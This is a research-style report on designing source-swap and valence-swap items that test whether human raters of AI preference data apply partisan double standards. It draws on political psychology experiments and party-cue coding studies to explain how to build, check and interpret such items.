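# Source-swap and valence-swap items for checking whether raters judge AI training data consistently

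## What a swap item is and why preference data might need one

A swap item is a control question that tests whether a person judges both political sides by the same standard. A researcher writes two versions of a text, differing only in one feature that should not affect the judgment, and places them among ordinary rating tasks. In a source-swap item, the versions differ only in the speaker, party or group they name. In a valence-swap item, two arguments or studies match in form and quality but support opposite political conclusions. The version that favours the rater's own side is called congenial, and the other uncongenial. The asymmetry is the congenial rating minus the uncongenial rating.

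Political psychologists have used matched pairs of this kind since at least the 1970s. This report considers using them with a newer group, the raters whom AI developers pay or ask to compare responses written by language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Developers train later models on those comparisons, so a double standard among the raters could end up in those models.

### How ratings become a reward model

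The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. First, raters read a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the better one, though some projects ask them to score a single response instead. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response raters would favour. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. The raters' choices and scores are the preference data.

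A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, usually connects the choices to the scores. It assigns each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about 73% of the choices, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable, so if 73 raters in 100 picked A, the fitted gap is about 1. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change them.

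The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. A rater who picks A because it is clearer and a rater who picks A because it is kinder to her party contribute the same label, and outsiders have little data for distinguishing them afterwards. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompts, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, but not reliably a rater identifier. Without identifiers, nobody can check afterwards how one person treated both sides. An auditor would have to plan the comparison before the rating starts, which is the practical reason for planting swap items.

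### Motivated judgment, and why ordinary checks miss it

Motivated judgment is judgment distorted by what a person wants to be true or wants to favour. The standard account is psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Kunda argued that people can reach the desired conclusion only to the extent that they can construct a reasonable-looking justification for it.

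That limit suggests looking for partisan bias in preference data where raters have to use judgement. A rater has almost no room to favour her party when checking a sum, but she has plenty when deciding which of two answers about immigration is more balanced, and she may believe that she decided on the merits.

Raters' politics are associated with their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative raters scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes a preregistered Dutch experiment, with a close replication in the United States, in which annotator characteristics such as ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances. Neither result establishes a double standard, because a conservative and a liberal may disagree about what counts as offensive and each apply their own view evenly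 to everyone. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) defines partisan bias more narrowly, as the tendency to evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them. This definition excludes that kind of disagreement, and detecting the bias it describes requires matched versions of the same information.

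Developers already run quality checks, but the most common ones are poorly suited to the problem. Attention checks use items with an obvious right answer to remove people who click without reading. Partisan raters read closely, perhaps more closely than most, so they pass these checks.

Agreement between raters is a worse check, since a shared lean can raise it. Suppose two responses are equally good, but most of the workforce finds one more congenial. Raters with no lean would split evenly, and any two of them would agree half the time. If each rater instead independently picks the congenial response with probability 0.7, two raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a majority vote of five picks that response about 84% of the time. A manager watching the agreement rate would see an improvement, and a rater with the opposite lean, or none, would look unreliable.

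Collecting more labels does not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about job stress. Averaging reduces raters' deviations if they are independent and centred on a stable target, but it does not remove deviations that persistently run in one direction, even when the raters never influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and report no results from raters, but the arithmetic is the same whether the shared bias comes from fatigue or from party affiliation.

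Asking raters to write down their reasons, as some projects do, may not resolve this difficulty. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested fifty people on a standard preference task. Four times each, the page that asked for a justification secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The sample is small, and the study swapped the rater's own choice, not a source or political direction. Still, if raters can justify choices they never made, their written reasons are weak evidence of why they made the choices they did.

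### The invariance principle

Swap items rest on the requirement that a judgment should not change when only an irrelevant feature changes. If R(c, f) is the rating of content c when it appears with irrelevant feature f, invariance means that R(c, f) = R(c, f′) for any two values f and f′. In a source-swap item, f is the speaker's name. In a valence-swap item, f is the political direction of the conclusion, and the rater scores the quality of the argument or method.

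Ghafouri and colleagues state a similar principle, that genuine preferences should be consistent across theoretically equivalent measurement conditions, and apply it to two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored the identical prompt and response more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, they compared harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Of 281 such comparisons, 70.8% differed by 15 points or less and 16.7% differed by more than 30. Inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks, and demographic and ideological traits were weak predictors of who was inconsistent.

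These figures confirm that the invariance test detects inconsistency that attention checks don't remove. But the "Hello" exchange had no party label, so much of the inconsistency has nothing to do with politics. An auditor therefore needs to know the noise floor, meaning how much one rater's scores differ when the same content is repeated with nothing swapped, before interpreting an asymmetry. The weak link between ideology and inconsistency doesn't rule out partisanship, because a rater who reliably favours her own side may be perfectly consistent when an item is repeated.

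The test also depends on the swapped detail being irrelevant. A speaker's party can change what a sentence plausibly means, and it is disputed whether a rater who judges the two versions differently has thereby shown a motive.

### Two example items

Two invented items are used as running examples. The share-trading item is a source swap, and it reads: "Members of Congress learn about new rules before the public does. Limiting their trade in individual company shares would remove the temptation to profit from that knowledge, and they could still save through broad investment funds." One version attributes this paragraph to a Democratic senator, and the other attributes the same paragraph to a Republican senator. The rater scores how well the paragraph makes its case, from 1 to 7. Suppose a Democratic rater gives it 6 under the Democratic label and 4 under the Republican one. Her asymmetry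 is 6 − 4 = 2. A Republican rater who gives the same two scores has an asymmetry of 4 − 6 = −2, because the Republican label is the congenial one for him. The topic suits a source swap because a senator of either party could believably have written the paragraph.

The minimum-wage item is a valence swap. An economist counts restaurant jobs in one state for the year before and the year after a minimum-wage increase. She has no comparison state and doesn't adjust for changes in the wider economy. Employment rises by 3% in one version and falls by 3% in the other. The rater scores how strong the evidence is that the wage increase caused the change. The rise in employment fits the views of raters who support higher minimum wages, and the fall fits the views of those who oppose them.

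The study is deliberately weak. A boom or a slump could have produced the result in either version, so a rater can find the same flaw whichever one she reads. If she notices it only when employment moves in the direction she dislikes, the asymmetry will show it. If she misses it both times and gives both versions the same high score, the asymmetry is zero, so a swap item alone can't detect that she judged consistently but badly.

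### What researchers have tested on raters so far

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to October 2026 found no published audit in which raters producing preference data for AI training received party-swap or valence-swap items. A company may have run one privately. Several published studies have some elements of such an audit, but none has all of them.

The closest study on a political topic is *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,000 crowdworkers and showed them pairs of near-identical, often toxic comments that named different groups, such as two religions. The workers decided whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other. Compared with Democrats, independents had 0.81 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment and Republicans had 1.10 times the odds, though the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not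 statistically significant. Because the workers saw both comments side by side, they could see the swap and were in effect stating a principle about fairness. Someone who endorses equal treatment in that setting could still score the two comments differently if they saw them an hour apart.

Swapping source labels changes pairwise choices of the kind that RLHF uses. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from crowdworkers on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. In the rephrasing task, workers chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with correct labels and 31.6% with reversed labels, although the texts stayed the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a similar reversal with 556 people judging literary style. The share choosing the AI text rose from 47.8% with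 correct labels to 61.5% with reversed labels.

That shift of 13.7 points is well under half of the 33 points implied by Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing figures, so an effect size from one task may not apply to another. The labels also differed. Haverals and Martin credited the human text to the novelist Raymond Queneau by name, so for human readers their swap changed prestige as well as authorship. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) also changed both, and found that readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when they believed that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them. None of these labels names a political side, so the studies show that a source cue can change ratings of a fixed text, but not whether a party cue does so among preference-data raters.

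Other research has studied political judgments of AI responses without using swaps. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in which 10,007 Americans compared the political slant of responses from 24 language models. The researchers removed the models' names, so the data can't show a source effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the method closest to a swap. Its researchers rewrote AI responses to exaggerate one non-political feature at a time and collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature. The same method could be used to exaggerate a partisan feature.

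Researchers have also tested models that act as raters. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical responses to prompts that differed only in the user's demographic group, and the model scored the responses higher in the white and male versions. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar test that uses short prefixes such as "I am a woman." In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), language models acting as evaluators agreed less with statements about COVID-19 policy when a label attributed them to a person from China. MIT News reported in 2024 that several open-source reward models trained on human preferences scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. A lean in a reward model could come from the raters, from the text the model was trained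 on before it saw any ratings, or from the choice of test statements.

The direct evidence on people and parties therefore comes from two older fields, political psychology and the coding of political texts. Most of it comes from political psychology, including the experiments pooled by Ditto et al., in which participants judged matched information that favoured one side or the other. In political text coding, trained coders or crowdworkers classify sentences from manifestos and speeches. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found in 2018 that coders use party names as a shortcut, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) builds on that result with tests on language models.

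Neither psychology participants nor coders do quite the same work as preference-data raters. Participants usually give their own opinions and aren't working for an employer. Coders use a codebook to sort statements into categories, which is closer to paid rating work, but they don't choose between two responses to a stranger's request. Raters may also spend much of their day on recipes and computer code, where there is no side they would want to favour. Results from both fields give reason to expect some asymmetry on political prompts, but they are a poor guide to its size.

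## Changing the attributed speaker, party or group

Researchers have built source-swap items in several ways, from inserting one word into a sentence to rewriting parts of a news report. The method affects what a gap between the two ratings can mean.

### Building the item

The auditor first needs a text on which both labels are believable. The share-trading paragraph qualifies, but a paragraph calling for the abolition of immigration detention would not, since few readers would believe a Republican senator wrote it. The auditor can check this by showing the unlabelled text to a separate group of readers and asking which party it came from. If nearly everyone names the same party, the other label will look like a mistake or a trick.

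Psychologist Geoffrey Cohen encountered this problem in *Party Over Policy* (2003), which reports experiments on American students. He invented two welfare policies, one more generous and one harsher than any real programme, and told some students that each policy had the support of the party they would not expect to back it. In a version that showed both policies side by side, he had to replace six participants who became suspicious when the policies had party labels, compared with one when the policies had no labels.

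Starting from real text reduces the risk. In *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?* (2022), Osmundsen randomly sampled 80 Associated Press articles about policy proposals and edited each into two versions, one with the party cues present and one with them masked, for an experiment with 8,000 Americans. He did this because the effects of party labels vary widely between experiments and depend heavily on the material, so one hand-picked text is weak evidence about labels in general. An auditor has the same reason to use many items and to draw them from the kinds of prompts that raters see.

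The second step is to remove anything that reveals the author. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2018), an experiment on the coding of Austrian election manifestos, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer deleted party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive wording, which in German can hint at the writer's politics. But the position itself can still suggest the source. Their appendix includes a demand that asylum seekers stay in separate, remote facilities until their cases are closed, which a reader would hardly expect from the Greens. It also includes a promise to take a clear line on asylum policy, which would make a better swap item because it could come from any party.

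To add the party label, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer inserted as few words as possible, changing "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" to "We Greens stand for...", "We Social Democrats stand for..." and so on. Political scientist John Bullock changed more of the text in a 2011 study of attitudes to health-care policy. The article texts in the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* report a vote on a state health-insurance bill. To swap the parties, he reversed the roll call (80 of 89 members of one party in favour, 62 of 69 members of the other against) and changed the affiliation of every politician in the story, but kept the arguments for and against the bill the same.

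Cohen's reports stated what share of each party in Congress supported the policy, but they also quoted invented politicians, and the quotations changed with the endorsement. A student might therefore have responded to the quotations instead of the party label. Cohen addressed this in a follow-up with 29 liberal students that used only the percentages. Their support for the generous policy averaged 5.20 on a seven-point scale with no party information and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it, so the label mattered even without the quotations. Still, an auditor who wants to attribute a gap to the label should change nothing else. For the same reason, "a Republican senator" is usually a better label than a famous name, which brings a personal reputation with it, as the novelist's name did in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

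In preference data, the label can go in the user's prompt, so the candidate responses can be identical in both versions. For example, a user might paste in the share-trading paragraph, say which party the senator belongs to, and ask whether the argument is sound.

### The unlabelled version and the check on readers

A third version with no label shows how much of a gap is a penalty on one party and how much is a bonus for the other. Consider the Democratic rater who gave the share-trading paragraph 6 under a Democratic label and 4 under a Republican one. If she would give it 6 with no label, her asymmetry of 2 is entirely a penalty on Republicans. If she would give it 4, the asymmetry is entirely a bonus for Democrats. Raters need different instructions in the two cases, and the asymmetry alone isn't enough to choose between them.

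In Cohen's second study, 54 liberal students rated the generous policy 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31 when neither had a label. The stringent policy's rating rose to 5.00 when it had Democratic backing, and the generous policy's rating fell to 3.20 when it had Republican backing. The students therefore rewarded Democratic backing and penalised Republican backing by similar amounts (1.69 and 1.55 points), although on different policies.

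Removing a party label doesn't entirely remove the party cue, because readers can guess who wrote the text. It can also require other edits. In Bullock's unlabelled article, a Democratic or Republican representative became an independent, and the head of a nonprofit group replaced a legislator who opposed the bill. These changes are small, but a reader might trust a nonprofit more than a politician.

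The last step is to check whether raters noticed the label and believed it. A rater who skips over the words "a Republican senator" will give both versions similar scores, and her asymmetry of zero will look like fairness. A rater who thinks the label is false may get the same result. Cohen asked his participants afterwards to recall what percentage of each party had supported the policy and what benefits it offered. In his first study he excluded five people whose recall was far off and two who had guessed the purpose. An auditor could ask a similar question after the rating, preferably among questions about other details, so that it doesn't reveal what the item is for.

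If raters suspect one label more than the other, discarding the suspicious raters may make the two conditions no longer comparable. It is safer to report the asymmetry both with and without those raters, and to replace an item if many raters disbelieve it.

### What party labels did to trained coders

In the Austrian experiment, ten coders each received 200 statements on immigration and the integration of migrants from manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. Each coder was randomly shown each statement either with no label or attributed to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. The coder then judged whether its stance on immigration and multiculturalism was positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. The instructions gave examples of positive and negative statements.

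This produced 2,000 decisions, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer analysed with an ordered logit model. The model places each statement on a hidden scale from negative to positive and estimates two cut-points that divide the scale into the three categories. If s is the statement's position without a label, b is the shift due to the label and c is the upper cut-point, then

P(positive) = σ(s + b − c),

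where σ is the function that also turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The full model includes a further term for each coder's general tendency.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, which reproduces the results, reports b as 1.18 for the Greens and −0.92 for the Freedom Party. The values for the Social Democrats (0.00) and the People's Party (−0.09) were not distinguishable from zero. These coefficients are in log odds, so a Green label multiplied the odds of a more positive category by about 3.3 (e^1.18), and a Freedom Party label multiplied them by about 0.4. The published version of the same replication gives smaller figures, 0.96 for the Greens and −0.75 for the Freedom Party, but their direction and statistical significance are the same. For these two parties, both versions also report 1.06 and −0.80 from an alternative model that treats differences between statements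 as random.

The Green label raised the probability of a positive code by 22 percentage points, with 19 of those points coming from the neutral category and 3 from the negative category. The extra positive codes therefore went mostly to statements that coders would otherwise have called neutral or unclear, and seldom to statements they would have called negative.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer conclude that coders use party names as a shortcut when a statement is ambiguous. A label can change more codes among ambiguous statements even if it shifts all statements equally on the hidden scale. A statement exactly at the upper cut-point has a 50% chance of a positive code, and adding 1.18 raises that chance to about 76%. For a statement four units below the cut-point, the same addition raises the chance from 2% to about 6%. The appendix finds no statistically significant difference in the shift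 between clear and ambiguous statements. The choice of texts therefore partly determines the size of the effect an auditor measures, and a set of unusually vague items will make raters look more susceptible to labels than they are in their ordinary work.

The shifts followed the parties' reputations, so they don't show that the coders favoured their own side. The Greens are known for welcoming immigration and the Freedom Party for opposing it, and a supporter of either party could use that knowledge to interpret an unclear sentence. Dividing ten coders by party loyalty would also have left too few in each group for a useful comparison. Using the label might even have made some codes more accurate, since real manifestos have authors, though whether a label changes the meaning of a text is left to the later discussion of motive.

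Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) have since repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human coders. In *LLMs as annotators*, the published version of the 2024 preprint, they gave the same statements and instructions to two ChatGPT models and two Llama models. Labels from the outer parties shifted the models' codes in the same directions as the human ones. Labels from the two centre parties also shifted the models' codes, though they had not affected the human coders. Telling the models to disregard the party did not remove the effect. With 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive subjects, the codes no longer differed systematically by party. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the models that developers now use as raters. The difference between subjects is still informative, because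 one would expect it if a label matters only where the party has a known position.

### Comparing raters by allegiance

To find out whether raters favour their own side, a study has to recruit people from both sides and see whether the same label moves them in opposite directions. Cohen's first study did this with 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all selected for their strong views. He gave each student a single report that combined one of the two welfare policies with one party's support. After exclusions, 72 students remained. The table shows their average support for the policy, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

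| Policy | Party in favour | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Stringent | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

The asymmetry is positive in every comparison. For liberals it is 1.47 on the generous policy and 3.15 on the stringent one, and for conservatives it is 3.75 and 1.86. Nobody saw both labels, so these are differences between groups. Averaged over the labels, policy content had no detectable effect on liberals' or conservatives' preferences, even though the policies differed by more than $500 a month in basic benefits.

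Party labels changed which policy students preferred even though they were still reading the details. In the third study, Cohen showed 31 conservatives both policies together. Without labels, they preferred the stringent policy by 4.71 to 3.00. When they read that Republicans supported the generous policy and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous policy by 5.00 to 3.57. The group with labels reported reading just as closely as the group without them and remembered about as many details. Students in the first study also said that party positions had contributed less to their attitudes (3.25 out of 7) than the details of the proposal had (5.71). A rater's assurance that she ignored the label is therefore weak evidence that she did, like the justifications in Wu's experiment.

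Still, these results don't transfer directly to preference data. Cohen recruited committed partisans and asked whether they supported a policy. A Democrat who trusts her party's judgement on welfare might reasonably support a bill because her party does. That trust gives her less reason to judge a paragraph well argued, and no reason to judge that a chatbot has summarised it correctly. The party label could also have caused the opposite shifts by changing what readers assumed about the policy. Liberals who inferred that a Democratic plan was kinder than it looked would have had a reason to like it more.

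Questions about visible facts leave less room for this. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed everyone the same video of a demonstration. Half the viewers believed it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed it was a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay people serving. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary, the viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit by the protesters against the police, who claimed to have broken up the demonstration because the protesters were threatening onlookers and blocking their way.

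Kahan and colleagues sorted viewers by cultural outlook, a measure of broad social values, instead of by party. Viewers with opposing outlooks who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Viewers who shared an outlook also disagreed sharply when each had been told that the protest was for a different cause. A general difference between the two cultural groups in what they count as a threat could explain the first disagreement but not the second.

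This swap changed the building and the people trying to enter it, as well as the protesters' cause. A viewer might think patients arriving at an abortion clinic are easier to intimidate than visitors to a recruitment office, and so see the same gesture as more threatening at the clinic. A rater judging whether a chatbot's response is hostile faces a similar problem, because hostility depends partly on who it is directed at.

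In *Motivated Reasoning and Yard-Sign-Stealing Partisans*, Claassen and Ensley (2016) applied the method to campaign tricks such as stealing an opponent's yard signs. Partisans judged the same trick more harshly when the other party had played it. The act needs almost no interpretation, so a party's reputation on policy can do little to change what readers think happened. However, readers who believe one party cheats more often could still treat its offence as part of a pattern. An auditor could use this design by asking raters to score the fairness of a chatbot's account of a misdeed, changing only the culprit's party between versions.

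### When labels matter less

In Bullock's experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, a bill's content affected attitudes more than party labels did, whereas Cohen's smaller experiments suggest that labels can override content. Switching Bullock's bill from an expansion of health coverage to a reduction moved attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale's length, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by only 9% to 11%. Bullock calculates that, on the same measure, reversing the parties' positions moved the attitudes of Cohen's students by 25% to 43%, and changing the policy moved them by 15% to 21%. On a seven-point scale, the label effect is about 0.6 points in Bullock's data and between 1.5 and 2.6 points in Cohen's.

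This could be because Bullock's participants were not all strong partisans, and because ten of the sixteen paragraphs in the article they read described the policy, compared with one or two in Cohen's reports. Bullock also found that party labels did not stop people from processing the policy content.

His review of earlier experiments includes a 1992 study by Riggle and colleagues that is relevant to pairwise ratings. Students who read about one political candidate changed their approval by 3% of the scale when the candidate's party changed and by 23% when his voting record changed. For students who read about two competing candidates, the party label changed approval by 10% and the voting records by only 1% to 2%. One study of how people judge politicians can't establish how raters judge AI responses. But RLHF mostly uses comparisons between two responses, so an auditor shouldn't assume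 that a label effect measured on single responses will be the same size in pairs.

People might rely on party labels because they know too little about the policy or because they aren't thinking hard enough. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both explanations in two large experiments. Exposure to policy information reduced the influence of party labels, but effortful thinking alone did not. If the same holds for raters, paying them to spend longer on each item would do little to reduce that influence, but giving them relevant facts might help.

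According to the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the study, some people may use policy details to reach their own view, while others may look in them for new signals of what their social group would support. Information may therefore not work by making people more impartial. The effect also varied by issue.

In an experiment described by LSE (2019), party labels had less influence on opinions of a policy when its ideological direction was obvious than when it was ambiguous. Democrats followed their party whether it favored sales taxes or income taxes, until the researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which surveyed the same people twice, found that party labels were less likely to change people's positions on issues they considered important, particularly when the label contradicted the party's usual ideology.

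A party label can influence ratings most when the text is short and its subject is obscure, and such texts are also easy to attribute to either party. An audit made up of them could detect partisan raters with relatively few items, but it would probably exaggerate the bias in ratings of long, detailed responses. To estimate how much bias has entered a dataset, auditors should use items that match the length, detail and subjects of its prompts, even though this requires more items.

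### Changing the group that a text is about

In a group swap, the speaker stays the same and the target changes. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke and it replies, "How can you tell who at a dinner party is a Democrat? Wait five minutes and they'll tell you." The other version replaces "Democrat" with "Republican", and the rater scores how acceptable the joke is as a response. The same method works for criticism, such as a complaint that bishops (or imams, in the other version) spend too much time on politics and too little on the poor.

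The text has to suit both targets equally well. Many jokes rely on a stereotype about one group and make no sense about another, so raters would score the swapped version lower because the joke no longer works. Factual criticism is even harder to swap, because an accusation may be true of one organisation and false of the other, and a rater who accepts the true one and rejects the false one is rating correctly. The dinner-party joke avoids both problems, since people make the same complaint about partisans of either side.

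A more serious objection is that some groups ought to receive different treatment. A joke about a small minority that has recently suffered violent attacks may frighten its members or encourage more attacks, while the same joke about a secure majority may do neither. Someone who rates the first joke as less acceptable could be applying a consistent rule about harm, but a test that requires equal scores would count her rule as a bias. Others reply that a chatbot used by millions of people should follow one rule for everyone, because any list of protected groups will reflect the politics of whoever wrote it. Lerner and colleagues found crowdworkers who held each view.

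A swap item can't settle which view is right, but the developer's rating guidelines can determine which score counts as correct. If the guidelines call for a difference of d points between the two versions, the auditor should measure

deviation = (score for group A − score for group B) − d.

Under a rule of equal treatment, d is zero. But suppose the guidelines require a joke about a persecuted minority to score two points lower than the same joke about the majority. A rater who gives the majority version 5 and the minority version 3 has followed them. A rater who gives both versions 4 has a deviation of −2, although she would have passed a test of equal treatment. If the guidelines don't cover such cases, a gap may show only that the developer never told raters which rule to use.

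For this reason, group swaps are most useful for detecting partisanship when the guidelines treat both groups alike. Democrats and Republicans are the obvious pair in the United States, since a developer that wants its chatbot to be politically even-handed has no reason to protect one party's voters more than the other's.

When the groups do differ in vulnerability, the auditor can change the setting so that the rater's stated principle and her political sympathies favor different judgments. For example, a rater might find jokes about Muslims less acceptable than jokes about Christians and explain that Muslims are a vulnerable minority in her country. The auditor could later show her the same two jokes in a request from a user in Egypt, where Christians are the minority. If vulnerability is her reason, the gap between her ratings should shrink or reverse. If the gap stays the same, she is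 responding to some difference between the groups other than minority status.

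## Reversing the political direction of an argument or finding

A valence swap is harder to build than a source swap because it changes the text's conclusion, and readers can have good reasons to treat two conclusions differently. An auditor can reverse the political direction in three ways, which differ in how much of the text stays the same.

The smallest change is to swap two column headings in a table of results. The numbers stay in place, but a table that favoured a policy now counts against it. A larger change is to flip a study's result while keeping the description of its method, as in the minimum-wage item. Some figures change along with the conclusion, but the sample, measurements and weaknesses stay the same.

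The largest change is to rewrite an argument so that the same kind of inference leads to the opposite political conclusion. Suppose one version is an argument against background checks on private gun sales, on the grounds that they would lead to a national register of owners and then to confiscation. The other is an argument against allowing guns in parks, on the grounds that they would then be allowed in schools and eventually in courtrooms. Both are slippery-slope arguments with two steps, but they share almost no facts, so a reader who finds one more plausible than the other may be right.

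### Exchanging the headings on a table

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional experiment and asked which conclusion the results supported. Some read about a cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Each topic had two versions, with the same numbers but the headings swapped. An invented table in the same format shows how this works.

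| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 60 | 20 |
| Cities without the ban | 27 | 3 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with the ban and in 90% of the cities without it, so the table counts against the ban. A hurried reader might wrongly conclude that the ban worked, either because crime fell in 60 cities with the ban and rose in only 20, or because it fell in only 27 cities without the ban. If the headings are exchanged, crime rose in 75% of the cities with the ban and in 90% of the others, so the same four numbers favour the ban. Kahan and colleagues also chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

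Participants with high numeracy (skill and care in using quantitative information) did substantially better than others on the skin-cream table. On the handgun table, answers divided along political lines and became less accurate. The division was widest among the most numerate participants. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people use their skill selectively to reach the answer that suits their political group.

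Later tests found the same political division but differed on the role of numeracy. A 2017 working paper by Kahan and Peters reported similar results from a large online sample. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 online participants six tables each, four about gun control, welfare enrolment, climate change and Obamacare, and two about medical treatments. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer fitted their politics, but this gap was no larger among the more numerate, who did better on every type of table.

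The later experiment used easier tables, in which comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer, so numeracy may widen the gap only on harder problems. In the figures that Ditto et al. compiled, the gap on Kahan and colleagues' handgun tables was clear for conservatives and close to zero for liberals. But Baker and colleagues found a larger gap among liberals, though they suspect that the liberals in their sample held stronger views than the conservatives did. An auditor therefore has no good reason to expect mathematically skilled raters to be fairer, or to watch one party's supporters more closely.

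Tables are especially useful for an audit because each version has a correct reading. If a rater reads only one version correctly, the auditor knows which answer was wrong, whereas if a rater scores one argument 6 and another 4, either score could be the mistake. Tables also suit pairwise ratings, since one candidate response can interpret the table correctly and the other incorrectly.

The numbers should be easy, so that difficult arithmetic can't explain why a rater misreads a table only when the result goes against their politics. Easy tables can still reveal bias, since Baker and colleagues found the political gap at every level of difficulty. The question should also ask what the numbers in the table show. Baker and colleagues warn that some people may read a looser question as asking what they believe after seeing the evidence, and a rater who answers that question honestly will look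 biased.

### Keeping the method and flipping the result

Many AI responses describe research, though few consist of a four-number table. The best-known experiment on how people judge descriptions of research is reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Its participants were 48 undergraduates with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not.

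The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) describes the procedure and reports a replication. The students came from a larger group of 151 at Stanford. One of the two studies followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states. The experimenters varied which method came with which result, so neither conclusion always had the better method. Students read a brief statement of a study's result, then read about its method and the criticisms of it. They rated how well the study was conducted and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8.

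The replication used the same format with 118 people online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings of how well the studies were conducted.

| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

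In both years, each side rated the study that supported its view higher and found it more convincing. The opponents in 1979 gave even that study a slightly negative score, so someone who saw only that score might have thought they were strict but fair.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* accepts their findings about ratings but rejects this conclusion, because the 1979 experiment had no control group. When the paper's researchers randomly varied how much evidence participants saw for each side, people's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever their starting position. So a person can rate a study lower because they dislike its conclusion and still learn from it. This is less reassuring about raters than about citizens, because a developer trains the reward model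 on the rating and never sees what the rater learned.

The 1979 design is better suited to measuring a group than an individual. Each student compared two different methods, so one student's gap could simply mean that she distrusts comparisons between states. Across the whole group, such preferences should roughly cancel out. An auditor who wants to score one rater should use the same method in both versions, or give the rater enough pairs for her method preferences to average out.

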